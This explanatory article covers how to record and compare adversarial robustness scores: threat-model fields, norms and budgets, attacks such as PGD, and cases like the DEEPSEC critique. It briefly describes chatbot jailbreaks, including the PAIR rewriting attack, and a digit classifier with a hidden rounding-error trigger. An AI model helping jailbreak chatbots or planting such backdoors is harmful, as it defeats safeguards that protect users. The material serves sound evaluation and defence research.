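# Metadata and indexing for comparing adversarial robustness results

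## What does a robustness score measure, and when are two scores comparable?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep working properly when someone picks inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually report it as a single percentage, such as the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, or the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get a chatbot to fulfil. Many such percentages have been published. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counted more than 11,000 references on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to mid-2024.

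People compare these percentages to decide which defence works or which model is safer. But the percentage depends on more than the model. It also depends on how far the attacker could change the input, which attack program ran and for how long, which test data it ran on, and what counted as a success. If those facts differ, the weaker model can get the higher score, even when both scores are honestly reported and correctly computed. The remedy is to store each score with these facts as a result record, in a form that a person or a program can search.

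### Adversarial examples, attacks and defences

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change people can hardly see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. They found the change by searching for whatever raised the network's error the most, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. An attack is a procedure for finding such inputs, and a defence is anything developers do to the model, or around it, to make attacks fail.

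A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an attack that takes a single step. For every pixel, it works out whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would increase the network's error, and then it moves all the pixels by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

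Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the error that training tries to minimise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues then tried adversarial training, a defence that mixes attacked images into the training data, and the error rate fell to 17.9%.

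This attack needs the network's weights to compute a gradient. An attacker who knows everything about the model has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the inside, and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. The type of access affects the score. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the undefended network with images computed on the adversarially trained one, its error was 40.9% instead of 89.4%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. The attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and capabilities make up the threat model.

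### Robust accuracy, and why researchers can only bound it

Take a classifier f, test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a set Δ of changes that the threat model allows. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every change in Δ, the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, also use:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f,\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\big]$$

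Each term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In most image research, Δ contains all changes that alter each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Δ includes making no change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Robustness is hard to measure because it depends on every allowed change to a picture, and there are too many to test. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values per picture. At a common budget of 8/255, each value can stay the same or move up or down by as many as 8 of its 256 levels. That gives up to 17 options per value and roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants of one picture. Testing variants at random is not much help. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

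Another approach is to reason through the network's arithmetic without trying any inputs. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit has two cases, so a brute-force solver may have to split a network of n units into 2ⁿ separate problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the networks grow. Their solver skips many of the cases and handled networks of 300 units. Approximating the answer is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the smallest harmful change that is within a factor of about ln n of the true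 value, when the size of a change is summed over all input values.

So researchers close in on the number from both sides. If an attack finds a harmful change for an image, that image is certainly not robust. If the attack fails, nothing follows, since a better attack may succeed tomorrow. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification works from the other end. A verifier, which is a program that looks for proofs, tries to show that no allowed change can alter the label. It usually does this by calculating with a simplified set of possible outputs that is sure to contain all the real ones. A proof settles the image, while a failed proof may only mean that the simplification was too crude. If images that the model gets wrong from the start count as successful attacks, then:

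$$\text{share certified} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA} \;\le\; 1-\text{share successfully attacked}$$

A network's robustness score can vary widely with the method used to measure it. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) tested a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. A fast verifier that uses linear programming certified 42% of the images. A more precise one that uses semidefinite programming certified 88%, but took about five and a half hours per image. An attack succeeded on 10%. The network's "robust accuracy" could therefore be reported as 42%, 88% or 90%, depending on the method, and the true value for those images lies between 88% and 90%. A second network, trained with the kind of bound that the fast verifier computes, scored 82% with that verifier, 40 points higher than the first network, but both scored 88% with the precise verifier.

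Mixing lower bounds with upper bounds is just as dangerous. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a "student" network that verifiers can handle, with the help of an ordinary adversarially trained "teacher". They tested both on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with a verifier and with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks:

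| Network | Certified (lower bound) | Survives AutoAttack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 0% | 41.99% |
| Student | 35.84% | 36.69% |

The teacher scores higher in one column and the student scores much higher in the other, and these data cannot settle which network is more robust. The student's robust accuracy lies within a range less than one point wide, but the teacher's could be almost anything up to 41.99%. Even the teacher's "about 0%" rests on ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within its 1,000-second limit.

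Several lower bounds can be combined into a better one by counting an image as certified if any verifier proves it robust. At the larger budget of ε = 0.25, the two verifiers that Maleki and colleagues used certified 14% and 22% of the images for their first network. Together they certified 36%, so they must have certified entirely different images. The two percentages alone are consistent with any total from 22% to 36%, so finding the actual total requires an instance-level record, meaning the stored outcome for each test input.

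### Attack success rate for language models

A chatbot's answer has no single correct label, so research on language models mostly counts the attacker's successes. The attacker starts with a list of n goals, typically harmful requests such as asking for help with a phishing website, and tries to get the model to comply. A jailbreak is an attack that does this by rewording the request, adding text to it or changing the model's settings. A judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or another model, decides whether a response counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals that the attacker achieves in the judge's view:

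$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad g_i = 1 \text{ if the judge counts goal } i \text{ as achieved, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that attack success rate, despite its name, is a share of goals rather than of attacks. An attacker may make hundreds of attempts at one goal, and an aggregation rule has to reduce their outcomes to one yes or no. The rule might require a single success among many attempts or, as in *The Great Pretender* (2026), success in repeated evaluations of the same prompt.

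Research on image classifiers also uses the term ASR. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of test inputs that an attack gets the model to misclassify within the budget ε, which equals 1 minus the robust accuracy under that attack. In both fields, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a stronger one might have reached a higher rate. For language models, the measured ASR is not even a reliable lower bound on the rate the strongest attack could reach, because a judge that mistakes harmless answers for successes inflates it.

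### A score is a function with six arguments

Researchers need to compare scores to find out which training ideas really improve robustness. Developers use these comparisons to check whether a fix has made a system safer. Regulators need them because, as Cinà and colleagues note, the European AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems.

For any of these purposes it helps to write the score as a function:

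$$s = S(m, \varphi, D, T, a, r)$$

- m is the model, in the sense of its weights.
- φ is the system configuration: everything else that shapes the output, such as image preprocessing or a chatbot's system prompt.
- D is the test data, or the list of goals.
- T is the threat model.
- a is the attack, including how long it may run. For a certified score, the verifier takes this place.
- r is the scoring rule, which for a chatbot includes the judge and the aggregation rule.

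A comparison is sound only if all the arguments are equal except the one under study, or if someone has shown that the remaining differences do not matter. If two scores differ in both the model and ε, readers cannot tell from the numbers alone how much of the gap comes from the model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would not help, because the two figures estimate different things. The quantity a score is meant to estimate is called its estimand, and two scores are comparable only if their estimands match.

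Changing only the attack can change a robustness score. The clearest case comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Adversarial training alone keeps only 47%, so the encoding looked like a large improvement. But the 80% came from an attack that worked poorly on the jumps between zero and one. A new attack replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation and reduced accuracy to 30%, below that of adversarial training alone. The model, data and ε were unchanged. The 80% was a valid upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack, but it was far above the true value.

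A score also depends on the test data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. Against the open chatbot Vicuna, PAIR achieved 58% of the goals that were new to the benchmark, and 83% and 81% of the goals from two older sources. A product name is also not enough to identify m. In the same work, the success rate of one attack on OpenAI's GPT models dropped to about 5% after the release of a set of jailbreak prompts, probably because of safety patches.

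Even the number format can affect a score. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), researchers gave a digit classifier a hidden trigger that responds to rounding errors. The classifier labelled 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at the other. This sabotage was deliberate, but it shows that a robustness certificate for the mathematical model of a network may not hold when the network runs on a computer.

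A threat model includes more than the perturbation budget ε. For example, some models compare satellite images of one place from two dates and mark what has changed. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) says that a robustness claim for such models must state, among other things, which of the two images the attacker can alter. It warns that evaluations with equal budgets can represent quite different risks.

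Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that papers' scoring rules differ on whether to count images the model misclassified before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and 425 of those are still classified correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is 57.5% over all 1,000 images, with the 150 initial errors counted as successes, and 50% over the 850. The gaps are larger for chatbots. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak method scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31, but the new method needed only one success among 392 responses per goal, while the older method got a single response.

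Some differences in settings have little effect on scores. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that querying certain models through a hosted service instead of running them locally changes ASR by at most 1 to 3 percentage points, which could explain a two-point gap but not a thirty-point one. Equal settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, however. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which one judge is right 80% of the time on two equally vulnerable systems but still gives them average ASRs of 0.46 and 0.60, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

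### Metadata, keys and indexes

Metadata are the facts stored alongside a score. The four invented records below are sorted by score and share the same test images, white-box attacker, scoring rule and software.

| Record | Model | ε | Attack | Robust accuracy (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 66% |
| 2 | A | 8/255 | single-step attack | 58% |
| 3 | B | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 52% |
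| 4 | A | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 44% |

Records 3 and 4 are the only pair with results for both models on the same test, and model B scores eight points higher there. Sorting all the records by score alone puts model A in the first two places, but record 1 used an easier budget and record 2 used a weaker attack.

Finding that pair requires a key, which is the set of fields used to look up a result and to decide whether two results answer the same question. For the question "which model is more robust?", the key contains every field except the model. An index is a lookup table from key values to matching records. Under "same images, 8/255, white-box, AutoAttack, same scoring rule, same software", it would list only records 3 and 4.

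The right key depends on the question. To find out which attack is stronger, a reader holds the model fixed and leaves the attack out of the key. This matches records 2 and 4, where AutoAttack lowers model A's score by 14 points more than the single-step attack does. To study the effect of ε, a reader would compare records 1 and 4. Whoever stores a record cannot foresee all these questions, so the record needs more fields than any one key will use.

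A record of a measurement also needs more detail than a good claim does. *Obfuscated Gradients* gives an example of a good claim for a defence, which states 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each pixel value by at most 0.031. The claim covers every attack within that limit, so a single better attack can refute it. But it leaves out the test data and the attack that produced the 90%. If record 2 left these out, nobody could tell its 58% from an AutoAttack result, and model A would again rank above model B.

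## How should the threat model be recorded?

A search for "8/255, white-box" finds the right records only if everyone who stored a result meant the same thing by those terms, and often they didn't. An ε of 0.031 may be 8/255 rounded, or it may be a slightly smaller budget that was actually used. One well-known benchmark described its attacks as white-box, although they were computed without access to the defended networks.

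For image classifiers, most threat-model fields describe the attacker's capabilities, because specifying a limit on how much an image may change requires a way of measuring change, a unit and a range of legal pixel values.

### Norm and ε

A norm reduces a whole list of changes to a single size. If an attacker changes the d pixel values of an image by δ₁ to δ_d, the two most common norms are:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$$

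The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every value a little. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and a limit on it lets the attacker choose between many tiny changes and a few big ones. The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values changed, are less common.

In their benchmark RobustBench, Croce and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, they use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The idea is that changes this small should never alter what the picture really shows. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, work with the same values and add reference budgets for other norms:

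| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

These numbers are on different footings, even within a row. 8/255 is about 0.031, so 0.5 looks like a budget sixteen times as large. But suppose an attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255. The ℓ2 length of that change is:

$$\sqrt{3072 \times (8/255)^2} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74$$

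Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget, produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. This is more than three times an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker who spreads that ℓ2 budget evenly can move each value by only about 2.3/255, but one who spends it all on a single value can move that value by half the brightness scale, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a record that gives "ε = 0.5" without the norm doesn't define the threat model.

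An ℓ2 budget also depends on the size of the image. If every value changes by 4/255, the ℓ2 length is about 6.1 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and about 8.1 for one of 299 by 299. Croce and colleagues point out that ImageNet models use different resolutions, so the record should include the input size with any ℓ2 budget. Some researchers avoid this problem by reporting the root-mean-square change, which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. By that measure, the CIFAR-10 change above is again 0.031 instead of 1.74. Both quantities are called "ℓ2 distortion", so the record has to specify which one it uses.

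An ℓ0 limit is ambiguous because it can apply to pixels or to individual colour values. A colour pixel has three values, so a limit of 120 allows up to 360 changed values if it applies to pixels, but only 120 if it applies to values.

### Pixel scale and valid range

Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most attack programs divide by 255 first, which is where fractions like 8/255 come from. Many networks then normalise the image, meaning that they subtract an average from each value and divide by a standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is close to 0.247 on the 0-to-1 scale. One and the same budget therefore has at least three sizes:

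| Scale | Size of the budget |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| After dividing by 0.247 | ≈ 0.13 |

The dangerous error is applying ε = 0.031 after normalisation. The attacker can then change the real pixel values by only 0.031 × 0.247, or about 2/255, which is a quarter of the intended budget. The defence's robust accuracy goes up, but the settings file still lists 0.031. Custom normalisation is common enough that Croce and colleagues list it among the difficulties of putting published models into one framework.

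Even on the 0-to-1 scale, rounding matters at the top of a ranking. On the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the late-2020 CIFAR-10 leaderboard marks six entries as using 0.031, roughly 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The best of the six ranked 15th with 53.57%, just ahead of two entries that used the full 8/255 and had 53.51% and 53.42%.

A difference of 0.1/255 could affect the ranking here. The 15th-placed network's accuracy falls from 88.70% without an attack to 53.57%, or about 4.4 points for every 1/255 of budget. At that rate, the missing 0.1/255 would lower its accuracy by around 0.4 points, which is more than its lead over either of the next two networks. This estimate is rough because accuracy need not fall at a steady rate, but the leaderboard still cannot establish the order of these three networks. The gap would be larger for an attacker who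 has to save the result as an ordinary image file. Such files store only whole brightness levels, so a limit of 7.9 levels permits changes of at most 7.

A record should therefore store ε as an exact fraction on a named scale, and state whether the limit applies before or after normalisation.

The valid range of pixel values is a separate field. Scionis and colleagues require the attacked image to stay between 0 and 1, in addition to limiting the change. This matters for MNIST, where most of each image is pure black. Without this rule, an attack with ε = 0.3 can set the background to −0.3, which no image file can hold, and may fool the network with an input that nobody could send to it.

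### Goal and knowledge

An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, and a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the same network has higher robust accuracy against targeted attackers. People who propose attacks tend to report targeted results, and those who propose defences tend to report untargeted ones, because each group picks the result that is harder to get. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender worries about malicious programs that are classified as harmless and may not care about the reverse. A record of a targeted result also needs to include the rule for choosing the target class.

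An attack's goal is easily confused with its search tactic, because an untargeted attack can still aim at specific classes. RobustBench's leaderboard headings include the word "Untargeted", yet one of the four attacks in AutoAttack is targeted. Scionis and colleagues likewise aim some of their attacks at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, but count any misclassification that results. The goal of those attacks is untargeted, and the aiming belongs with the attack's settings.

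The record should list what the attacker could see and what stayed secret, because "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe an attacker's knowledge. Carlini and colleagues describe black-box attackers who may see the predicted probabilities or only the predicted label, may have a limited number of queries, and may or may not have the training data. Even a white-box attacker may not know, for example, the random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each image. Carlini and colleagues accept such a secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system.

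### The DEEPSEC case

Comparisons can go wrong when records lack the fields above. In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform for testing many attacks and defences side by side, at a leading computer security conference. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) argued that several of the DEEPSEC paper's main tables were meaningless, mostly because they did not account for threat models.

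DEEPSEC scored each defence by its average over all attacks, but an attacker would use the attack that works best. If a defence stops nine attacks completely and always falls to a tenth, its average is 90% and its robust accuracy is 0%. The average also combined norms, with about 50% of the weight on ℓ∞ attacks, 45% on ℓ2 and 5% on ℓ0. Carlini explains that a score of 60% then means that an attacker who picks a norm at random, and then a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time. A defence named NAT scored highest on CIFAR-10, even though earlier attacks had already reduced its accuracy below that of Madry and colleagues' adversarial training under every norm.

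The rival method's designers had claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 only for ℓ∞ changes below 0.031, but DEEPSEC also tested it with ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks. Carlini and colleagues regard tests outside a defence's stated threat model as useful research, but not as a break of the defence. To distinguish such tests from breaks, a record needs to include both the threat model that the evaluators tested and the one that the defence's designers claimed.

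DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual 8/255, and went up to 0.5 and 0.6 in some tables. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. A deterministic classifier gives that grey picture a single label, and CIFAR-10's test set is split equally among ten classes, so robust accuracy at this budget can't exceed 10%. Any higher figure means the attack failed. A program could run this check on every stored result, but only if each record includes the norm, ε, pixel scale and valid range.

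In DEEPSEC's MNIST results, the attacker did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which is a warning sign. This is impossible for the best attacker, who could ignore the extra budget, but it can happen with the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which always moves every pixel by the full ε and can overshoot.

The DEEPSEC team replied to Carlini in a public discussion thread about the code, *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (2019). They said that the literature had no uniform standard for ε, that published values ranged from 0 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, and that Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 for CIFAR-10. They added that budgets above 0.1 served only for comparison. Carlini countered that the papers with large values study a range, and that anyone who picks a single value should pick a representative one. The team had a point about the missing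 standard, but the precedent they cited was weak. Goodfellow and colleagues had applied their 0.1 to a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, not to plain pixel values, so without a stated scale it isn't clear that the two values of 0.1 were the same budget.

The argument about what the attacker knows is more instructive, because the two sides mostly agreed on the facts. The DEEPSEC team computed adversarial images on an undefended network and then fed them to the defended networks. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the team pointed to the start of their paper, which defines the setting as "non-adaptive and white-box", meaning that the attacker fully knows the target model but is unaware of any defence. They also objected that nobody can prove an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, is the best possible.

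DEEPSEC computed its attacks on an undefended baseline network, so the attacker had no inside access to the defended networks and sent them no queries. Carlini called this a black-box, transfer-only setting. He reported that, before DEEPSEC's own conference had taken place, a speaker at another conference had quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting. The paper defined what it meant by "white-box", but the speaker repeated the label without the definition. A field for "network on which the attack was computed", with the entry "undefended baseline", would have prevented the confusion.

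Another DEEPSEC comparison was misleading because the two success rates had different denominators. Two attacks that aim for the label the model rates least likely had success rates of 39% and 16.3% against the same defence, so the first looked stronger. But DEEPSEC counted only images that had already fooled the undefended network, which were 134 of 1,000 for the first attack and all 1,000 for the second. The first attack therefore fooled the defended network with about 52 images, and the second with 163.

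Later benchmark designers accepted the critique. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) repeats several of the objections and reports curves over a range of budgets. Croce and colleagues test each network only under the threat model it was trained for.

### The budget that the attack really used

All these fields describe what the attacker was supposed to do, but an attack program with a bug can do something else. In 2024 several of the field's most experienced attackers reported close to zero accuracy at 8/255 for "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that combines predictions from many layers of a network on several noisy, rescaled copies of the image.

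Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two designers, then checked the attack's code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the error he found. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its change within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort measured a largest change from the original of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255.

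The attackers acknowledged and corrected the mistake. The new version of their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), reports robust accuracy of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62% and 48% under AutoAttack. These figures are based on 100 test images each. The defence was still much weaker than its designers had claimed, though not as weak as the faulty attack had suggested. Fort got a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100, but with a stronger version of the defence, so the two results don't contradict each other.

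Anyone who filed the original result under "ε = 8/255" would have copied the setting correctly but stored a false record. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final attacked images to disk and testing them with a separate script. That script can also compute the largest distance from the original images, which deserves its own field next to the intended ε. It must measure only the final images, because one of the corrected attacks deliberately starts with three times the budget, then reduces it to twice the budget and finally to the real limit.

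### More than one budget, more than one norm

A single ε is one point on a curve. Scionis and colleagues use attacks that search for the smallest harmful change to each image, and store its size d(x). The robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose stored distance is larger:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

The smallest adversarial perturbation an attack finds for an input is an upper bound on the true minimum. But if the record includes this distance for each input, readers can look up the result at either 0.031 or 8/255 without running anything again. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and doesn't return these distances.

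The choice of perturbation budget can change how networks rank. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places within that range. At the usual ε = 0.5, one network has 71.1% robust accuracy and another has 58.9%, but the second ranks higher at a larger budget. Under ℓ∞, they observed only one such reversal beyond the usual budget.

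The norm matters even more. These are four of their CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracy under AutoAttack at the reference budgets:

| Norm used in training | ℓ1 (12) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ∞ (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

A different network scores best in each column. The network with the best ℓ∞ result has only 9.1% robust accuracy under ℓ1, so a collection that stores "robust accuracy: 66.5%" without the norm would badly mislead readers concerned with changes to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms.

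For an attacker who may choose the norm separately for each image, researchers report union accuracy, the share of images that survive every norm tested. It can't exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, but it can be much lower. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a defence on CIFAR-100 that kept 28.40% accuracy under ℓ1 but had a union accuracy of 18.23%, so roughly ten images in every hundred survived the ℓ1 attack and fell to one of the others. Like combined certificates, union accuracy requires an instance-level record, because the separate accuracies don't determine it. For the ℓ2-trained network in the table, they are consistent with any union accuracy from 0% to 43.1%.

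Union accuracy needs a budget for every norm, and there is no single agreed set. *S2O* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports it at two different sets:

- ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5 and ℓ1 12
- ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.5 and ℓ1 12

A key with the fields "CIFAR-10, union accuracy" would match both, although the attacker in the lower line has four times the ℓ∞ budget and three times the ℓ2 budget.

Scionis and colleagues propose a way to rank defences without choosing any ε. Their index divides the area under a network's curve by the area under the best curve that one could assemble from all the networks in a reference pool. The record then needs no field for ε, but it needs one for the pool, because adding a stronger network can lower the index of the existing networks even though they haven't changed. For this reason, Scionis and colleagues have fixed and released their pool. The index still needs a norm.

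Norms only roughly measure what people notice. Fort found that even changes within 8/255 can alter what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience took an attacked picture of a house for a road, as the model had. The test was informal, with two pictures and a short list of answers, but if the true label can change, some "successful attacks" aren't errors. Croce and colleagues list threat models meant to follow human perception more closely, including rotating or shifting the image, changing its colours, and making small changes in another network's internal representation. A norm and an ε on pixels can't describe any of these. A rotation needs a limit in degrees, and a change in another network's representation can't be reproduced unless the record identifies that network. It's better to give each type of change its own fields than to force them all into one column for ε.

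### Labels for certified and corruption results

A certified result can share every threat-model field with an attack result, but it is a lower bound and doesn't belong in the same ranking. RobustBench leaves certified results out and refers readers elsewhere for them. A collection that holds both needs a field for the type of bound. For certified results, it also needs the name and version of the verifier in place of the attack. The version matters because verifiers have bugs. Talluri describes SoundnessBench, a test suite that exposed errors in three established verifiers.

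Some certificates hold only with a certain probability. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image, perhaps a thousand, and takes a vote. The record should include that probability and the number of copies.

Results on common corruptions look similar, but they involve no attacker, as Croce and colleagues stress. Researchers blur the test images or add noise, fog and so on, at several levels of severity, and report the average accuracy. Suppose a network gets 90% on foggy images, 80% on noisy ones and 40% on blurred ones. Its corruption score is 70%, but an attacker who could choose the corruption would reduce its accuracy to 40% or less. Other researchers do study such worst-case corruptions, so the word "corruption" alone doesn't show whether a score is an average or a worst case.

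Here is how the threat-model part of three CIFAR-10 records might look:

| Field | Attack result | Certified result | Corruption result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of score | upper bound | lower bound | average |
| Allowed changes | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | listed corruptions and severities |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1, before normalisation | 0 to 1, before normalisation | 0 to 1, before normalisation |
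| Valid range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Goal | any wrong label | any wrong label | no attacker |
| Knowledge | weights and all defences | covers every attacker | no attacker |
| Attack computed on | the defended network | not applicable | not applicable |
| Largest measured change | 8/255 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Threat model claimed by designers | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | none |

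The ε field needs a separate value for "not applicable". If a program stores 0 instead, a result on corrupted images becomes indistinguishable from one on unchanged images. If it leaves the field blank, readers can't tell whether ε doesn't apply or someone forgot to record it.

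## What must be recorded about the attack?

Three evaluations of one CIFAR-10 defence measured its robust accuracy as 52.4%, 18.50% and 7.40%. They used the same perturbation budget but different attacks, so a record also needs fields that describe how the attacker searched.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to train robust networks and to test them. It repeats the single step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times at a smaller size, and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the budget:

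$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y))\big)$$

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute how a small change in each pixel value would affect the network's error J, also called the loss.
3. Move every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π. For ℓ∞, it takes any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, and resets it to the nearest allowed value.
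5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then perhaps start again from another random point.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 3. If the random start puts it at 104 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first step moves it to 107 and the second to 110. The projection then cuts it back to 108, and it stays there in later steps.

Every choice in this procedure can change the score, starting with the loss. Attackers commonly use cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If p is almost 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the image stops moving. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy under a cross-entropy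 attack. When they divided the network's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, the attack began to work. They also designed a loss that is immune to such rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. With this loss and five restarts, the same network's accuracy was 44.50%.

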